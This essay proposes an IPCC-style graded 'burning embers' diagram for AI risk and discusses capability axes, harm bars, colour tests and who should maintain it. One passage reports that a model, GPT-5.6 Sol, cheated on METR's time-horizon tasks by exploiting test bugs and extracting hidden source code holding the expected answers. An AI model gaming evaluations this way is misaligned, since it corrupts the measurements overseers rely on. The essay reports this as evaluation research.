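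Other researchers give slow harms far more weight. Grey and Segerie separate decisive systemic risks from accumulative ones, such as the gradual concentration of power, mass unemployment, and people losing skills because they depend on AI. Raman and colleagues first defined their thresholds by dangerous abilities, then widened them after workshops with outside experts. They now expect the most likely insidious risks, such as large-scale discrimination, to come from the combined effect of many AI systems in important areas.

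Capability alone is also the wrong axis for such harms. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If that number doubled, dependence on AI could spread a great deal without any model becoming more capable. The IPCC had a similar problem with sea level rise and ocean acidification, and gave some of those embers their own axes.

| Harm | How it arrives | What a threshold can do | What a graded bar adds |
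|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | As a single event | Require safeguards before release | The rising chance of an attack |
| Growing fraud | Bit by bit, over many models | Little, if each step is small | The total so far |
| Cyberattacks | Both ways | Guard against an attack on critical systems | The growing number of ordinary attacks |

Cyberattacks belong in both groups, because thousands of small thefts add up and one attack on a power grid could be a catastrophe. A single cybersecurity rating combines the two kinds of harm, and whichever one determines the rating will hide the other. The two would need separate bars, much as the IPCC gave separate bars to extreme weather and large-scale singular events.

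## Building a graded diagram of AI risk

Nobody appears to have published a diagram of AI risk made the way the IPCC makes its embers, but some figures have parts of one. *AI Systems of Concern* (Matteucci, Avin and colleagues, 2023) includes a chart of capability against "Property X", a cluster of traits such as agent-like behaviour, strategic awareness and long-range planning, with a danger zone marked on it. The paper compares the chart to power generation, which endangers the climate only when total capacity and carbon emissions are both high. But the danger zone is based on argument rather than an assessment of evidence.

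MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a heat map that colours 24 AI risks by how likely a large panel of experts thought each level of harm was between 2025 and 2030. The map has no capability axis, so it can't show how the risks would change with a more capable model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a burning embers diagram. It estimates the yearly harm from nine kinds of cyberattack at different AI test scores, but doesn't convert the results into risk levels.

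### Four candidates for the axis

**Training compute**, the number of calculations used to train a model, is the closest counterpart to greenhouse gas concentration. Developers can plan it before training begins, and governments can write rules about it. But it is only loosely connected to harm, because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of calculations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one capability index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step, came out in September 2024. Models without this technique have gained 6 points a year. Two models with the same training compute could therefore belong at very different heights on a bar.

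**A time horizon** is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Hours are easier to understand than index points. But METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, had trouble measuring the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

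| How METR scores the cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The last figure is about 24 times the first, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. If a bar turned from yellow to red between 16 and 64 hours, Sol would be yellow by the standard method and solid red by the other two. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

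The right way to score cheating may also differ between bars of the diagram. A model that breaks into the hidden part of a test hasn't done the software task, but it has shown a skill that a cyberattacker would want.

**Tests of a single skill** are closer to the harm. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises of the kind used in security competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for a model to detect, exploit or repair. Yet *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) found that no existing cybersecurity test linked its scores to concrete threats, such as a ransomware attack that a model carries out alone. Such tests also quickly become too easy. According to Murray and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20 per cent of Cybench, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later the same year, solved 55 to 60 per cent. And if every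 bar had its own test, readers couldn't compare the bars at one level of capability.

**A capability index** allows that comparison and can extend upwards as researchers add harder tests. On Epoch's index, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. The index has three faults as an axis:

- A point has no meaning outside the index, and a general score says little about any one danger. A model could gain several points by getting better at mathematics without becoming more useful to a criminal.
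- The scores are uncertain. Epoch's 90 per cent intervals for two of OpenAI's earlier models, o1 and o3, are each about 3 points wide, which is roughly two and a half months of progress at the recent rate.
- The mix of tests changes. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company with an index of its own, dropped a science test that models had saturated and gave more weight to tests with secret questions. This is like replacing a thermometer halfway through a temperature record.

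An index is still the best choice for a figure with several bars. The designer can reduce the third fault by naming the version of the index and recalculating the scores of all earlier models whenever it changes. Tests of single skills can then serve as evidence for where a bar changes colour, and a second scale beside the bar could show the scores on those tests.

### Which harms get a bar

The European Union's code of practice for advanced AI names four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) maps these risks to the abilities behind them. Raman and colleagues also found relative agreement among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on the main categories, so a short list could draw on existing ones.

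*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) has a much longer list. In a three-round Delphi study in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks. They expected that, without extra safeguards, the most severe harm would come from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. Dangerous capabilities would make a poor bar because they are what the axis is meant to track. Competitive dynamics would too, because competition between developers is a reason for models to move up that axis too fast.

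These five bars would cover the harms that depend most on what a model can do:

- **Ordinary cybercrime and fraud**.
- **Major cyberattacks**, which need different evidence because researchers can count ordinary crimes but have few major attacks to study.
- **Biological and chemical weapons**.
- **Loss of control** of an AI system.
- **Manipulation**, meaning large-scale deception and political interference.

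This list leaves out unemployment and inequality, the centralisation of power, and environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave each of these more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years, even with pragmatic safeguards. These harms grow with the use of AI, so they belong in a companion figure with AI use on the axis. Publishing only the capability figure would make them look less important than the experts judged them to be.

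### A test for each colour

Each colour needs a test that a panel can apply at a given level of capability. The tests proposed below use thresholds from Saeri and colleagues, whose scale defines "severe" harm as more than 99 casualties or $100 million in losses, and "catastrophic" harm as more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

| Colour | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| White, undetectable | Investigators have looked for harm from AI's help and found none, and controlled tests with people show no significant effect |
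| Yellow, moderate | Investigators have traced real harm partly to AI, or a controlled test with people shows that AI makes serious harm easier |
| Red, high | AI at least doubles the expected yearly harm from severe events |
| Purple, very high | AI at least doubles the expected yearly harm from catastrophic events, and people could not quickly contain or undo the damage |
| Grey, not assessed | Nobody has done adequate studies at this level of capability |

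Grey marks a lack of research, which the IPCC's white does not distinguish from a lack of harm. The distinction matters more for AI because a new model may be only weeks old, and little studied, when somebody reads the figure. The panel should also mark the kind of evidence behind each colour.

Doubling is an arbitrary choice. Twice a tiny risk is still tiny, so the figure should also show the estimated amounts. Without AI there is no risk of losing control of an AI system, so that bar has no baseline to double and would need a fixed yearly probability instead.

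Estimates for rare events may also be too rough to show a doubling. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating novel or rare harms in broad bands, such as factors of ten, rather than as exact probabilities. A panel that followed this advice would have to require a tenfold increase or accept low confidence for a smaller one.

The borrowed amounts also involve a value judgement. Treating 1 million deaths as equal to $100 billion values each life at $100,000, far less than safety regulators in rich countries usually assume. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the same level may not be equally severe for different kinds of harm. An "authoritarian lock-in", for instance, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

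### With and without safeguards

The IPCC drew nine embers for Australia and New Zealand twice, once with low and once with moderate adaptation. An AI figure could also draw each risk twice, once for a model without its refusals and monitoring and once for the same model with a stated list of safeguards.

The experts seem to think safeguards would make a large difference. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carry on as now, but only five with pragmatic safeguards. The MIT AI Risk Initiative shows the two sets of estimates as pairs of markers joined by lines. Neither scenario specifies how capable the models are, so the change can't be read as a shift along a capability axis.

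Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, limit how long the second bar stays true. A company can make its own model refuse dangerous requests, but users can strip such refusals from a model they run themselves. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points. (At 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months, so neither figure should be used to calculate the other.)

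If open-weight models stay four months behind closed ones, safeguards on a new closed model will prevent misuse of its abilities for only about that long. The second bar should therefore carry a date, or separate the protections that depend on the model from those that don't. Software patches and screening of synthetic DNA orders, for example, still work when the attacker has an open-weight model.

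### A worked ember for major cyberattacks

Four events from 2025 and 2026 illustrate how a panel might place a bar on Epoch's index. The OpenAI ratings come from the company's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

| Event | Best index score at the time | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025: Anthropic reports that attackers used its AI in a spying campaign | About 150 | Real misuse |
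| February 2026: OpenAI launches GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model treated as High in cybersecurity | 156 | Company label, applied as a precaution |
| 2026: GPT-5.5 completes the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks on computer networks | 159 | Simulation |
| September 2026: OpenAI names GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity | 167 | Company label |

Turning these points straight into colours would be mostly unjustified, even though the result would look precise and have a source for every number. Yellow would be complete at 150, red would come in between 156 and 159, and purple would start at 167.

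Using company labels is circular because OpenAI assigned High and Critical after judging what its models could do. Plotting those labels against a capability index mainly shows that more capable models score higher. It doesn't show how much damage they cause. The February label was also a precaution, so it is weaker evidence of a dangerous ability than readers might assume from the word "High". A more cautious company would have applied it sooner, and the bar would have turned red at a lower score even though the danger was the same.

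Simulated attacks are better evidence because somebody outside the company can watch the model succeed or fail, but they cover only part of the risk. Murray and colleagues calculate harm from four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does.

Suppose 20 groups each attempt five major attacks a year, 1 per cent of the attempts succeed, and each success causes $200 million in damage. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If AI raises these figures to 24 groups, 7.5 attempts each, a 1.2 per cent success rate and $220 million in damage, the expected harm rises to about $475 million a year. This is more than double, which meets the test for red, although no single factor rose by more than half. A simulated attack gives evidence mainly about the success rate, which rose by only a fifth in this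 example.

A success in a simulation shows roughly where an ability appeared only if a less capable model failed the same simulation. If GPT-5.5 passed at 159 and a model at 156 failed, the ability appeared somewhere between those scores. If nobody tested the earlier model, the ability could have appeared at a much lower score. Three points is also about the width of Epoch's interval for a single model, so even the order of the two middle events on the axis is uncertain.

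The misuse reported in November 2025 is the strongest evidence of the four because it actually happened. But Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and outsiders can't check most of the details. The attackers must have started before the report came out, and the model they used may not have been the best available. These problems cast more doubt on where yellow should begin than on whether it belongs in the diagram.

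With the proposed tests, the bar without safeguards might look like this:

| Transition | Straight from the events | With the proposed tests | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetectable to moderate | Complete at 150 | 145–150 | Medium |
| Moderate to high | 156–159 | Starts at 156–159, end not known | Low |
| High to very high | Starts at 167 | Not placed | None |

Most of the second version's upper half is a blur from yellow towards red, and everything above 167 is grey. It is less striking than the first, but it would give readers a fairer idea of what researchers know.

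A measured rise in losses, or an estimate that covers all four of Murray and colleagues' factors, would be better evidence for red. In their models, expected harm is above the no-AI baseline in seven of nine scenarios with the AI of 2025, and significantly higher still for an AI that could reliably solve both sets of hacking tests. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that disclosures of software flaws rose after Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared. The rise could mean more danger or less, since defenders can repair flaws they find first before anyone exploits them.

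### The trial with 153 novices

Unlike the cybersecurity evidence here, the evidence on biological weapons includes a controlled test with people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. Their tasks together modelled how to build a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

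The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), and five without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant.

AI did seem to help with some steps. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. More of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

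Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from AI hindering people to AI more than doubling their chance of success.

The trial can be used to colour the ember at only one point. The best models that summer scored between 147 and 150 on Epoch's index, and under the proposed tests the bar would be white there, with low confidence. GPT-6 Astra scores 167, and no comparable trial with models from 2026 seems to have come out. The bar should therefore turn grey above 150, because extending the white would treat a result about old models as reassurance about new ones.

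The trial also shows that a written test can be a poor measure of the danger it is supposed to indicate. AI models had already beaten expert virologists at troubleshooting questions, but a beginner in the lab still had to ask the right question and recognise a wrong answer. A panel that relied on written tests alone would probably have coloured the biology bar too early. The trial did not study people with professional training, who might get more out of the same models.

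### Asking what a capability would do to the risk

No experiment can measure the yearly chance of an epidemic, so the upper half of a biology bar has to come from judgement. The largest attempt so far to collect such judgements is Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which the Forecasting Research Institute summarises in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with strong records in general forecasting, to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then to estimate it again assuming AI had reached particular abilities.

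| Assumption | Median expert's chance for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 per cent |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5 per cent |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25 per cent |
| The same, with safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4 per cent |

The last two rows are the numerical equivalent of a paired ember. The experts estimate that the safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the increase. But part of this protection depends on developers being able to keep their models from being misused, which is hard to guarantee for open-weight models.

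A risk of 1.5 per cent would turn the bar red if red meant a doubling of risk, but not if it meant a tenfold increase. The order of the rows is more puzzling. Enabling half of all non-experts to make influenza sounds far more dangerous than doing well on a written test, yet its median risk is lower. Experts might take success on the test as a sign that AI would also help trained biologists. Still, a panel drawing a bar would have to notice such reversals and ask its members to explain them.

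Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. If the conditional forecast was right, the estimated risk should then have risen to about 1.5 per cent.

In a later survey, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 forecasters and experts about the novice trial before its results came out. The median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3 per cent, the same as the earlier baseline. The two surveys asked different people slightly different questions, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. But it suggests that people assume more when they imagine AI passing a test than the test turns out to show. A colour based on forecasts of what would happen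 if AI gained an ability should be reviewed once AI has gained it.

Parry and colleagues' respondents had expected 27 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks, about five times the actual share. After hearing the results, 26 of the 65 who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

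The same survey almost provides a better axis for the biology bar. When respondents considered a future trial in which 25 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5 per cent of the others, their median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. By that estimate, AI would have to make novices about five times as successful before the risk doubled and the bar turned red. Even the upper end of Hong and colleagues' range, 2.62 times, is well below this. The comparison is loose, because that range describes a typical task, whereas the survey question concerned the whole sequence.

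*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses a different method to estimate yearly risk from a capability result, applying a simple model based on past attacks, expert judgement and comparable events. Six experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed it and arrived at similar medians, but all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

Surveys that ask how likely a catastrophe is by a given date are less useful for an ember, because experts can give the same answer for different reasons. Saeri and colleagues' experts put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 2030 at 21.5 per cent. An expert who expects fast progress could give that answer, and so could one who thinks today's models are already dangerous. The survey's estimates may also be too high. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the other six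 had 5 per cent, and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be about 89 per cent. The categories overlap, so the true total would be lower. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies.

Murray and colleagues did ask about capability in their Delphi study, which gives an idea of the work involved. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For one ransomware scenario, each expert had to estimate up to ten factors at five levels of capability. That meant giving up to 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revising them after a discussion. One expert apparently overlooked the starting value and estimated that a factor would be three times lower with AI's help than without it.

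Panel members could answer questions about named models and tasks instead of choosing an exact index score. "Would a model that solves this exercise double the harm?" is easier to think about than "Does risk become high at 159?" *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes such a mapping, from a few distinct levels of capability to values for each part of the risk. Once the panel has answered, the organisers could look up where models with those abilities fall on the index.

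### Who should draw it, and how often

Developers have the most evidence about their models and the strongest interest in a pale bar, which indicates low risk. Outside testers have less interest in the result but also less evidence. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. METR says this review did not lead it to change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Globaia reports that in November 2026 METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

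An independent panel would therefore need a right to see confidential results, which no diagram can create by itself. The panel should also mark any transition that rests on evidence the public can't check. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, calling for independent evaluation, tiered disclosure, and institutions able to maintain risk models over time.

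The *International AI Safety Report 2026* was written by independent experts with full discretion over its content, and they would be a reasonable choice for the panel. Governments approve IPCC summaries line by line, which gives a figure political weight but would be too slow for one that needs redrawing within months. Governments could instead approve the tests for the colours, which involve values and should change rarely, and let the panel place the transitions.

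The IPCC's timetable would be far too slow for a diagram of AI risk. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes the IPCC's main product as an assessment report every five years. At 14 index points a year, AI models would rise by 70 points between two such reports, while the whole ember in the worked example, from the first reported misuse to the first Critical rating, covers 17 points.

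Even a panel that finished in six months would see the best models move up by about 7 points while it worked. It should therefore judge levels at least that far above the best current model, with low confidence where it must, or its newest colour will already be out of date on publication. A workable schedule might have three speeds:

- **Within days of a major release**, the organisers add the model's name, date and score to the axis. The colours stay as they are.
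- **Every six months**, the panel reviews the transitions that new evidence affects. A serious incident or a new controlled trial should bring the review forward.
- **Every two years**, the panel reconsiders the bars and tests, applying old and new tests side by side where they differ.

Large AI models could do some of the routine estimating. Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate experts and repeat the ransomware estimates. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70 per cent. A diagram based on these estimates could understate the risk, and readers would have good reason to object to an AI model rating the danger of AI models.

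The dates on the axis would also show how quickly the risk changed, which the climate bars leave out. In one illustration, the IPCC coloured each year from 2020 to 2090 according to the risk at that year's projected temperature. An AI version could colour a strip of past months in the same way, so that a reader could see whether the last change of colour took three years or three months.

When a model scores higher than anything the panel has assessed, the organisers should leave the bar grey at that height, even if the colour just below is yellow. They should also say who has the evidence to fill it in and when the panel will meet. If the grey section keeps growing, readers will at least learn that developers are releasing models faster than the panel can assess them.
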